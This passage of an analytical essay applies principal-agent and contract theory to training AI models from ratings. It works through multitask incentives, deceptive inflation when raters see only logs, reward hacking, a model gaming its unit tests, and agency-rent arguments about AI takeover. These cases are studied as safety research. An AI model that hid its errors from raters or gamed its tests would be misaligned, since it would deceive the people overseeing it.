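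In the larger translation job, the one-period contract costs the publisher 20 on average, compared with a flat 16 if she could see the translator's effort. At any flat wage between the two, both are better off than under the one-period contract. Suppose she reviews him after 100 jobs. A careful translator satisfies 80 customers on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so if she sets the quota 12 lower, at 68, he fails well under 1% of the time. But he could also neglect 30 jobs and still expect to reach the quota. Over 10,000 jobs, the standard deviation is only 40, so a margin of 120 is just as safe for him and allows him to neglect only 3% of the jobs.

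Radner lets the allowed shortfall, B, grow faster than the square root of the review length, R, but more slowly than R itself. As reviews get longer, an honest agent's chance of failing shrinks towards zero, and so does the amount an agent can shirk per job and still pass. He makes the penalty period proportional to R, so that the penalty is large enough to deter shirking throughout a long review. The agent still works while bearing almost no risk, so the result approaches the first best.

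The scheme requires a patient agent. If the translator values each job at 99% of the one before, a penalty 100 jobs away counts for 37% of its full weight, and one 10,000 jobs away counts for almost nothing. Luck must also be independent from one period to the next. Radner's argument fails in general if the agent learns something at the start that keeps affecting the results. The principal must be patient too, because she could save money by abandoning the agreement early. The agent deters her by threatening to return to minimal cooperation. Radner notes that the result still holds if she can bind herself in advance, which a training team can do.

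Even a patient agent does not work steadily. A translator with 68 satisfied customers after 80 jobs can neglect the last 20, and one with only 40 can no longer reach the quota and has little reason to keep working. Radner suggests sharing the gains from successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls.

*Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) weakens the case for long reviews. It compares them with contracts that adjust the agent's prospects after every period. Pooling results across periods makes the evidence more precise but requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects nearly cancel out. As the parties become more patient, both kinds of contract approach efficiency at essentially the same rate. The gain from pooling is large, however, in a 1987 model by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which the agent works for many periods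 but consumes only at the end.

Long reviews help little in training a policy. Their main advantage is that they reduce the agent's risk, and a policy is not risk-averse. A single score for 100 answers also doesn't show which ones were good, so the developer would need more samples. Long reviews suit human raters better, because a company that employs them for months can compare their average accuracy with a standard. But a long review doesn't remove bias from the signal. If customers prefer fluent translations to accurate ones, 10,000 of their verdicts will give a precise measure of fluency, not accuracy.

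### Evaluators with interests of their own

Raters paid by the hour may not share the developer's goals. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would make self-interested employees act as a team. One rule pays a wage only for the correct decision. It separates good employees from bad ones, but the head of the organisation must know the correct decision. With raters, the developer would pay for agreement with answers it already trusts, which does not help with questions nobody can yet judge. Giving everyone a share of the total payoff requires much less knowledge, but everyone loses when one person makes a mistake. Groves also proved that if the organisation's units interact only through the head, some pay rules lead unit managers to report truthfully without requiring the head to know anything more.

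Shared rewards also weaken effort. Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, gives an example of two partners who split their output equally. Each bears the full burden of his own effort but receives half the benefit, so both make half the efficient effort. When luck also affects the output, working together repeatedly may not solve the problem, however patient the partners are, because neither can tell whether a poor result came from the other's low effort or from bad luck. A developer can avoid this by recording each rater's verdicts separately instead of only the panel's final score.

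Individual rewards can discourage coordination. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Dessein, Garicano and Gertner in which managers work hard only if their pay depends on their own unit's results, but this pay leads them to coordinate too little with other units. Similarly, editors who earn a bonus for each fault they find in their own chapter would have little reason to look for clashes with the next chapter.

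Adding supervisors does not remove the problem, since they need supervision too. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, traces this idea to Calvo and Wellisz, in whose model an owner monitors supervisors so that they will monitor workers. In an earlier model by Williamson, each layer of management loses a fixed proportion of output. If each layer keeps 90%, three layers keep 73%. Mookherjee also reviews work, starting with Jean Tirole's, on supervisors who collude with the people they supervise. An AI judge that shares the policy's preferences might be too lenient even without colluding.

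### When the evaluated party wants a high score

Even evaluators who share the publisher's goals face a translator who wants their approval. More information still cannot hurt the publisher if she can commit to a rule, because she can commit to ignoring the information. Person-by-person optimality also still applies, but only if she accounts for how the translator will respond. A new instruction to one editor may improve his verdicts on existing manuals but make future manuals worse as the translator adapts to it. Likewise, a developer cannot tell whether a rating rule is good by testing it on stored answers, because a policy trained under that rule will produce different answers.

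Editors can still safely divide separable work as long as somebody reads every part. Faults between parts are more dangerous here than in team theory, which treats them as accidents with a known frequency, because a translator who gets full marks for each half separately has no reason to make the halves agree. If ten editors always read the same ten of a manual's 45 pairs of chapters, he can neglect consistency in the other 35. If the publisher draws ten pairs at random for each manual, the editors have a 22% chance of finding any given clash.

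Management by exception is weaker still, because the translator can learn what triggers a meeting. If the editors meet when a definition changes, he can avoid a meeting by using the term in its new sense without defining it, so some meetings should be random. The case for using different kinds of evaluators becomes stronger, because an agent who finds a mistake they all share can exploit it every time.

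Conflicting interests also change what evaluators should accept as evidence. Garicano and Prat discuss a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which a listener can check a claim or rely on cues about the speaker's credibility. For example, a mathematician can work through a proof or trust its author's reputation. The parties rely more on cues when their interests match more closely. A rater should therefore give little weight to a confident tone from a policy trained to win approval, and ask for evidence that a limited reader can check. Experiments with debate and assisted raters test whether models can supply such evidence.

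## The view that partial evaluation can make behaviour worse

An agent who wants a high score may neglect whatever nobody checks. In Gil and Mondria's model of divided attention, this does the manager no extra harm, because the employee would have neglected the unwatched task anyway. In multitask theory, however, even a correct and precise measure of one quality can leave the principal worse off than if she had measured nothing.

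### Two tasks that compete for effort

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested. A model with only one kind of effort can't represent the opponents' worry.

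Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies only to an agent who does some work without a bonus, since a bonus can draw effort away from a task only if the agent already puts effort into it. They consider this realistic for people, who may enjoy their work up to a point. A language model also meets the condition because of its earlier training.

Suppose a translator on a flat wage takes some care over both accuracy and clarity. Let x and y be the changes in his effort on accuracy and on clarity, starting from those levels, and suppose they burden him by

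½x² + ½y² + cxy

The number c measures how strongly the tasks compete. If it is positive, the more he works on accuracy, the more tiring he finds any work on clarity. The publisher can measure accuracy perfectly and clarity not at all, so she pays him b for each unit of x. He adjusts both efforts until no small change would benefit him, which requires

x + cy = b  and  y + cx = 0

The second condition gives y = −cx, so each extra unit of effort on accuracy reduces effort on clarity by c units. Combining the two conditions gives x = b/(1 − c²).

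If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the publisher when it goes into accuracy and v when it goes into clarity, the bonus changes the joint surplus by

(b(1 − cv) − ½b²) / (1 − c²)

and the best bonus rate is 1 − cv. The table compares three cases with a flat wage.

| Bonus rate | Independent tasks (c = 0, v = 1) | Competing tasks (c = ½, v = 1) | Competing tasks, clarity worth double (c = ½, v = 2) |
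|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.38 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 1.5 | +0.38 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

The publisher should pay exactly what accuracy is worth to her when the tasks are independent. If the tasks compete, that rate is no better than paying no bonus, because the translator puts 1.33 more units into accuracy but 0.67 fewer into clarity, and the extra burden on him cancels the net gain. In the last column, every positive bonus does harm, even though accuracy is measured perfectly.

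If clarity were worth three times as much as accuracy, the formula would give a best rate of −0.5, so the publisher would pay the translator to be less accurate. But the translator could collect that money by adding a few mistakes at the end, which takes no effort and frees no effort for clarity. Holmström and Milgrom point out that the best bonus is then zero over a range of cases. Accuracy and clarity do not always compete for effort, however. If checking the meaning of a sentence also helps the translator write it clearly, so that c is −½, the best rate rises to 1.5 when v is 1, and both qualities improve.

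Their general formula, for a noisy measure of the first task and no measure of the second, is

best rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes burdensome, C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other, and rσ² is the agent's risk aversion times the variance of the noise. Noise can shrink the bonus but not change its sign, because it appears only in the denominator, while competition between the tasks appears in the numerator and can shrink the bonus or change its sign.

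Holmström's proof does not cover this case, because it relies on the assumption that the principal wants a little more of the effort her signals detect, and in the table's last column she does not. No other payment rule based on accuracy would help her either, because any extra effort it induced on accuracy would reduce effort on clarity by half as much.

### When any bonus does harm

The result is more extreme if effort is a single stock, like hours, that the agent can move freely between tasks. Holmström and Milgrom apply this version to home improvements, where contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job with none of these unmeasured qualities is worth nothing to her.

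On a flat wage, the contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he divides them as she wishes. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour on the deadline worth more to him than an hour on details, so he spends no time on details. Suppose he works eight hours and the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on details and the hours spent on the deadline. An even split gives a value of 4, but a one-cent bonus reduces it to zero. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

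This sudden collapse happens only if the contractor is perfectly indifferent between tasks. With the translator's burden, a small bonus does only a little damage. Training is probably closer to the translator's case, because each further change from the starting model adds a larger penalty than the last.

Holmström and Milgrom cite several facts that fit their theory. Bonuses for punctuality are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality relatively easily. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents on commission. This evidence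 is indirect, because none of it shows an agent's unmeasured work getting worse after a bonus is introduced.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes one such case. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Gibbons also describes a case where piece rates worked, in which a firm that installed car windscreens switched from salaries to pay per windscreen and its output rose. Installing a windscreen is a narrow job that is easy to check, and Gibbons thinks such jobs are unusual.

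A principal can respond to a distorted measure in ways other than weakening the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only for the first. They also suggest that an employer who can't measure a task well can use rules instead of pay, forbidding the activities that compete with it. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) proposes hiring managers whose own preferences favour the poorly measured task. Developers could similarly try training separate models for checkable and uncheckable work, stopping a coding model from editing the tests that grade it, or starting with a model that already cares more than it should about whatever the raters miss.

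### A measure that points in the wrong direction

A measure can also distort behaviour when the tasks do not compete. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally does not achieve the first best, even if the agent is risk-neutral. Feltham and Xie's model of congruity makes the loss easy to calculate, and Gibbons gives a simple version with two tasks.

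The agent's efforts a₁ and a₂ are worth f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the principal, but her measure records g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The burden on the agent is ½a₁² + ½a₂², so work on one task doesn't make the other harder. At a bonus rate of b, he chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The measure therefore fixes the proportions of his effort, and the bonus rate affects only the amount. The joint surplus is

b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

where f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and g·g and f·f follow the same pattern. The best rate is f·g divided by g·g, and the surplus is then

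½(f·f) × cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows that f and g describe. The first best is ½(f·f), so the squared cosine is the share of it that the principal and agent can achieve with this measure. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that noise multiplies this share by a second factor, 1/(1 + rσ²/(g·g)). That factor is 1 for a risk-neutral agent, so for a policy in training only the angle matters.

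Unless f and g are at right angles, some bonus rate improves on a flat wage. If the angle is wider than a right angle, that rate is negative, so the principal should reward low scores. Any rate more than twice the best one leaves the two parties jointly worse off than no bonus.

Suppose a rating rises equally with accuracy and flattery, while a unit of accuracy is worth 1 to the publisher and a unit of flattery costs her ½. The squared cosine is 0.1, so the best use of this rating achieves a tenth of the first-best surplus. As the incentive on this same rating gets stronger, the surplus falls from 0.06 at the best rate, ¼, to zero at a rate of ½, and at a rate of 1 the publisher and translator together lose ½.

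Gibbons reports Baker's later argument that it is a mistake to judge a measure by how closely it tracks the true outcome. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But a manager whose pay depends on earnings will still neglect long-term work, which raises only the share price. The same mistake is possible with reward models. Fluency and accuracy may be correlated in a stored set of answers because stronger models wrote the answers that had both. A reward model that measures only fluency would then predict expert grades well, but training on it would improve only fluency.

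Baker's agent also knows more than the principal about his circumstances and can act differently in each. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as having many tasks. A language model could likewise treat each kind of prompt as a separate task, so a rating that is right on average could still lead it to be careful with code but not with medical advice.

Budde combines this model with competing tasks. The relevant angle is then between the efforts that the measure induces and the efforts the principal would ideally choose, and it depends on the agent's costs. In his example, the principal values only the first task and the measure counts both equally, so the ordinary squared cosine is ½. The adjusted figure is ¾ if the tasks help each other to a certain degree and ¼ if they compete to the same degree. For the translator in the last column of the earlier table,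 the adjusted angle is a right angle, which is why the best bonus was zero.

If every task is valuable and none competes with another, a partial measure does harm only when the incentive is too strong. When tasks compete, harm begins at a weaker incentive, and sometimes any incentive does harm. A measure that rewards something the principal dislikes, such as flattery, has the same effect even when tasks don't compete.

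### An agent who can shape every measure

Holmström's repairman can lengthen the average time between breakdowns but cannot change the random variation around that average. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, think this describes managers badly. In their model, the agent can choose any probabilities for the combinations of outcomes and measures. Following the economist Benjamin Hébert, they assume that his burden depends on how far these probabilities diverge from the ones he finds least burdensome. Developers use a penalty of this form when they train a policy.

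This change removes the likelihood ratio from the contract. In Holmström's model, many payment rules induce the same effort, and the principal uses likelihood ratios to find the cheapest. An agent who can choose any probabilities leaves her no such choice. The exact solution to the training problem, read backwards, gives the reward that produces a desired policy:

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

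If β is 0.1 and the developer wants one answer to become three times as likely relative to another, the gap between their rewards must be about 0.11, however informative the answers may be about anything else. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, study such agents with a wider class of costs. They find that the desired probabilities determine the contract's payment for each output, and conclude that "informativeness plays no role".

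In a companion paper, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun revise Holmström's principle accordingly. A signal is valuable if it improves the principal's estimate of the outcome she cares about, whether or not it is evidence about the agent's action. If she can pay for that outcome directly, further signals have no value. Suppose a publisher can observe a translation's true quality. Under Holmström's principle, she should also pay for hours at the desk if they are further evidence of effort, but under the revised principle she should ignore them, because a translator who can shape every measure would spend effort logging hours that don't improve the translation.

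If the principal can't observe the outcome, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun recommend that she estimate each thing she values from the available signals, weight each estimate by how much she values that thing, and base pay on the weighted total. This contradicts Banker and Datar's older result that a measure deserves more weight if it is precise and responds strongly to effort. Studies of executive pay do not settle which result is right. One that Bonham and Riggs-Cragun cite found that noisier measures received less weight in cash pay but more weight in total pay. For a rubric, the new result would mean weighting criteria by their importance, even if judges agree much more often about the minor ones.

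The estimates must be correct for the behaviour the contract produces. Suppose half of a starting model's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant. Of the confident answers, 80% are correct, compared with 50% of the hesitant ones. If training makes every answer sound confident and changes nothing else, only 65% of confident answers are correct, and a score based on the old figure is 15 points too high. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun find that the best measurement rules are conservative for this reason. They discount whatever the agent can inflate, so the final estimate is right on average.

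Real policies have less freedom than this theory assumes, since a model cannot solve a problem that is beyond its ability, but they have much more freedom than the repairman. The revised principle therefore seems the better guide to features that a model can easily change, such as tone, length and format.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues study what happens when a developer does not correct for what raters cannot see. The raters are otherwise ideal. They share one standard of quality, choose between outputs as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, and would judge correctly if they saw everything. But they see only part of each trajectory (the sequence of events that an AI agent's actions bring about), so they form beliefs about the rest and judge the trajectory by its average quality under those beliefs.

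With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns these judgements exactly. For any policy,

average score = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which raters judge trajectories too favourably, and underestimation is the average amount by which they judge them too harshly. Unless one policy has both the highest score and the highest true value, the policy with the highest score has a lower true value than the best policy. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both.

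Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which overestimation rises and the score rises with it. The term does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy reduces underestimation but lowers true value. For example, a child might vacuum whichever room his parents are in. They get a better idea of how much he cleans, but he doesn't clean any more than he otherwise would, and he gets in their way.

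Both failures can occur when an AI agent installs a program and the rater sees only the log. Suppose 60% of installations succeed. A success is worth 10, a failure that the user notices is worth 0, and an unnoticed failure is worth −2 because the user goes on to build on it. The rater values a log with errors at 0 and a log without errors at 9, since she allows for a small chance of an unseen failure. The agent can also print a long report that proves what happened, but this wastes user time worth 0.5.

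| Behaviour | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print errors when they occur | 6.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Hide all errors | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Print a long report | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Training on these scores favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. If the developer makes hiding impossible, training instead favours the long report, which is called overjustification.

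Lang and colleagues explore whether developers could repair the scores by modelling what raters believe. In this example, that could remove the preference for long reports, because the developer would know that an installation with a short, clean log is worth 10. It would not stop the agent from hiding errors, because a clean log still scores higher than an error message even if the rater learns that agents hide errors and values a clean log at only 5.2. The developer needs another signal, such as an audit. If she audits one installation in ten, hiding a failure is no longer worthwhile when the score for a failure she catches is below −81. Rewards in training have no lower limit, so she can set such a score, although a rare and extreme reward may make learning unstable.

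The theorem compares the trained policy with the best possible one, so it doesn't imply that training on partial observations is worse than not training. Suppose the original agent succeeded only 30% of the time and printed its errors, for a true value of 3. If training raises its success rate to 60% but also teaches it to hide errors, the true value rises to 5.2. The user is better off on average but now has failures she doesn't know about. She would be worse off than before training if each unnoticed failure reduced the true value by more than 7.5.

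### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang make the broadest claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They apply Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI training and conclude that any optimised agent will underinvest in qualities that its evaluators do not cover. They start from four axioms: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation reduces them to a smaller number, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. They later add a fifth axiom about tools.

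Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort as if it gave each dimension i the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not

Here wᵢ is the dimension's true importance, rᵢ is the reward for it, and λ is how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the developer's goals as the agent has absorbed them. Dividing this weight by wᵢ gives the distortion index, which is lowest for the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never get more than the ideal amount of effort.

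Suppose accuracy and clarity are equally important, each with a weight of 1, and each improves with the square root of effort. The evaluation covers only accuracy and rewards it at 0.9, and λ is ½. The index is then 0.95 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and the agent puts 78% of its effort into accuracy instead of the ideal 50%. Total quality falls from 1.41 to 1.35.

This example also contradicts one of the paper's corollaries, that a covered dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. Accuracy has an index of 0.95 but gets too much effort, because only the relative sizes of the indices matter when the budget is fixed.

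The index is still useful because developers can estimate it before they release a model. A developer can calculate how a reward model's score changes when an answer becomes longer or more flattering, whereas an employer can rarely find out exactly how a bonus scheme responds to each kind of work. If the score rises faster than the answer's real value, Wang and Huang expect the trained model to overdo that quality, which is how they explain sycophancy and excessive length. To make the estimate, the developer must also know how much each quality is really worth.

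Wang and Huang's fifth axiom is that each tool an agent can use, such as a search engine or a calendar, adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair in a fixed share of the possible pairs of tools. If half of all pairs add a dimension, 10 tools give about 33 dimensions and 100 tools give 2,575. An evaluation team that covers two dimensions per tool would cover 62% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 8% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. They predict that the same model will neglect unevaluated qualities more when it has more tools, which researchers could test directly.

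Counting dimensions can exaggerate the problem, because many pairs of tools may hardly matter. A developer can also check the final result instead of every pair. If an agent books the right flight on the right day at the right price, it has probably used its search engine and calendar together correctly.

This points to a gap in the main proof. Suppose the evaluation is a single score equal to the output's true total value. The score satisfies the axiom of finite evaluation because it reduces many dimensions to one, and the axiom does not restrict how this is done. Yet an agent that maximises this score does exactly what the developer wants. The distortion comes from the formula for the agent's weights, which assumes that the evaluation measures some dimensions separately and gives the others no weight.

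Wang and Huang anticipate a version of this objection and reply that a single score gives the agent only one direction to improve in and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it matches the principal's objective. In Feltham and Xie's model, a single measure achieves the first best when its angle to that objective is zero, and Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's best aggregate is the objective itself. The number of dimensions matters in practice because a judge who condenses hundreds of them into one score will probably get some of the weights wrong, and the harm depends on the size of those errors.

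The paper also makes two conjectures about more capable agents. Beyond some level of ability, an agent may gain more from producing work that is hard to evaluate than from improving the work. Extra capability could then make the developer worse off until evaluation improves enough to match it. Wang and Huang say they have only a partial argument for this. The argument depends on evaluators covering fewer dimensions as outputs become more complex, which seems plausible for human raters but less so for automatic tests of results.

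The main theorem, like Lang and colleagues', compares the agent's behaviour with perfect behaviour, not with what the agent would do without evaluation. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent would behave perfectly without evaluation, because when all rewards are zero its weights are proportional to the true ones and it divides its effort ideally. Partial evaluation can only make such an agent's behaviour worse, but no developer would need to train it.

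The conclusion changes if the untrained agent weights the two qualities wrongly. Suppose they are still equally important, but the agent gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 and clarity a weight of 1. It then puts 96% of its effort into clarity, and total quality is 1.18. If the evaluation covers only accuracy and rewards it at 1, with λ still ½, the agent puts 59% of its effort into accuracy and total quality rises to 1.41, almost the ideal. If the evaluation covers only clarity at the same reward, the agent puts 99% of its effort into clarity and total quality falls to 1.09.

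## The view that learned agents are not parties to a contract

The agents in the economic models know how they will be paid and choose their work accordingly. A language model in training, by contrast, receives no offer that it could turn down, and the developer uses the reward to alter the model instead of waiting for the model to respond to it. On this view, Holmström's theorem does not transfer to training, and the value of a rating needs a different explanation.

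### What the proof needs

Holmström's principal must leave the agent at least as well off as he would be elsewhere, so the publisher in the larger translation job has to pay the translator extra for bearing risk. A policy has no other job and cannot refuse training, so the developer does not have to compensate it for risk. A policy trained to maximise average reward is indifferent to risk in any case.

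Holmström also assumes that the agent foresees his pay. A translator who reads that careless work is fined can avoid it without first being fined. In training, a penalty changes a policy only after the policy has produced a penalized output, or one similar enough for the training to generalize. Suppose a disastrous output turns up once in a million samples and a training run takes 100,000 samples. There is a 90% chance that the run never includes one, and the penalty then has no effect, however severe it is. Mirrlees's scheme of rare and extreme punishments, which can bring a human agent close to the first best, would usually leave this policy unchanged.

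### Turner's argument about reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues more broadly that trained models generally do not aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button.

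Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, in the same way that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making that their main goal. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor.

Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, the family that developers use to train language models from ratings. Some other algorithms guarantee a policy that seeks reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a distant reward back through every situation that could lead to it. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A reviewer of Turner's essay agreed that models are not by definition reward-seekers, but thought various forms of reward-seeking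 very likely and pointed to Claude Sonnet 3.7 gaming its unit tests.

Turner also reports a dispute with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had told a workshop that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that they were talking about different things, because a training procedure can search for high reward without producing a policy that searches for it. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes learning from acting, since an agent can keep acting after training stops.

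Ratings can be valuable on either account, because a developer needs them to make well-rated behaviour more common, and Turner agrees that they do. The two accounts differ about opportunities that never came up in training. Contract theory predicts that an agent will take a profitable shortcut as soon as it notices one. Turner's account predicts that a policy will keep its habits unless it happens to take the shortcut and reward reinforces that behaviour. But Turner had not analysed models that begin with language training, which have read about rewards and graders before they receive their first rating.

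### The dispute over agency rents

Economists and AI researchers have also debated whether agency theory can predict how dangerous a capable agent would be. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described a future in which machine learning makes society ever better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, while systems that seek influence gradually take control. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this scenario does not fit the economics of agency. An agent whose principal cannot see everything may earn an agency rent, which is pay beyond what he needs to take the job. In the smaller translation job with no fines, for example, the translator earns 4 for care that costs him 2, so his rent is 2.

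Hanson argued that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest rents. His example is a twelve-year-old monarch, who is not obviously worse off with a cleverer adviser. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is different.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents. He said it did not, and that he was concerned that ordinary rents would make AI systems rich, so that people would lose their share of influence over the future and might face a conflict later. Agency models cover an agent's earnings but not how it uses them.

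After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson also knew of only two papers about a principal who is less rational than her agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a principal who uses an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide. Garrett replied that if she thinks only of carbon capture, and another chemical reaction would also remove the gas but kill everyone, she could pay for that reaction. He thought economists had rarely studied such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

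The principal must also be able to enforce the contract. Armstrong (2019) objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that advisers sometimes depose child monarchs. Economists seldom include this kind of failure among agency problems.

The complaint about principals applies to much of the theory of limited overseers. Li and Yang's manager can afford only a few grades, but she knows exactly how probable each output is when the agent works and when it shirks. But a rater who mistakes fluent prose for accurate prose does not know she is making this mistake. Enforcement is less of a problem in training, because the developer applies the reward by running code. Carlier and Davidson suggest replacing the wage in these models with another resource, such as computing time. That might suit a deployed agent with a budget, but a policy in training receives nothing it can spend.

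### From a rating to an update

In the basic policy-gradient rule, the model produces an answer y, receives a reward r(y), and the developer changes its parameters by

step size × r(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives to y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the answer more likely. Since π(y) × ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y), the average over all possible answers is

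Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) r(y)

The average update therefore moves the policy in the direction that increases average reward fastest.

This rule resembles Holmström's model even though no one offers the agent a contract. His likelihood ratio f_a/f is the derivative of log f with respect to effort, so ∇ log π is the same quantity for an agent with billions of parameters instead of one level of effort. The average update also has the same form as the left side of his condition on the agent's choice, ∫ U(s(x)) f_a(x, a) dx = V′(a). A self-interested agent under contract chooses effort so that the two sides are equal, while the training algorithm continues until the gradient of the reward balances that of the drift penalty, which keeps the policy near the starting model. Holmström's principal has to build the likelihood ratio into the payment rule, but the training algorithm multiplies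 every reward by it automatically.

Now suppose the rater reports r(y) + e, where e is an error. If e averages zero for every answer, the average update stays the same and individual updates vary more. If e instead averages b(y), the average update becomes

∇ Σ π(y) (r(y) + b(y))

A bias that is equal for all answers to a prompt, such as uniform harshness, does no harm because the answers' probabilities sum to one and their changes cancel out. But if a rater is harsh only towards hesitant answers, the developer is training the model on a different objective, and extra ratings only make it pursue the wrong objective more precisely. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) notes that some errors in reward change which policy is best.

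In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe how such bias commonly arises when people reward means as well as ends. A rater might give extra marks for references because references usually accompany accuracy. The policy can then earn those marks by adding references without becoming more accurate.

### The price of a noisy rater

If a rater approves good answers with probability p and bad ones with probability 1 − p, her errors do not average to zero for each answer, because she can only underrate a good answer and overrate a bad one. But she treats all good answers alike and all bad ones alike, so her errors narrow the gap between their average ratings without favouring any other quality. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the average update then keeps its direction and is multiplied by J = 2p − 1, at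 least in methods that subtract the average reward for a prompt without rescaling.

When p = 0.6, J is 0.2, so the developer needs five times as many steps to move the policy equally far. Each verdict is still either 0 or 1, so the noise in a single update is about as large as with a perfect rater. To stop this noise from building up over the longer run, the developer also needs about five times as many ratings per step. The total rises 25 times, and in general by roughly

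1 / (2p − 1)²

The table compares this number with the average wage when a publisher relies on a quick check of the same accuracy.

| Accuracy of the rater | Average wage | Ratings needed for each one from a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1,275c² | 2,500 |
| 0.55 | 55c² | 100 |
| 0.6 | 15c² | 25 |
| 0.7 | 4.4c² | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.2c² | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.4c² | 1.6 |

The wage formula is c²p/(2p − 1)², so apart from the unit c² the columns differ only by the factor p. The wage and the number of ratings both depend on how well a verdict separates good work from bad, but for different reasons. The wage is high because extra money satisfies the translator less and less and he cannot pay fines. If he were risk-neutral and could pay fines, even a rater right 51% of the time would add nothing to the average wage. A policy is already risk-neutral, but the developer still needs 2,500 times as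 many ratings from such a rater. The developer can stop buying ratings when training ends, though, while the publisher pays the wage on every translation.

A developer who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a method from the study of mislabelled data, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same correction:

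corrected reward = (verdict − share of bad answers passed) / J

On average, the corrected reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. In the smaller translation job, customers are satisfied with 80% of careful translations and 40% of careless ones. J is then 0.4, and the corrected rewards are 1.5 for a satisfied customer and −1 for an unsatisfied one. Multiplying them by 2, the translator's cost of care, gives 3 and −2, the payments that secured the first best with a risk-neutral translator who could pay fines. With that kind of agent, the contract and the corrected training reward are the same unbiased estimate of whether the work was good.

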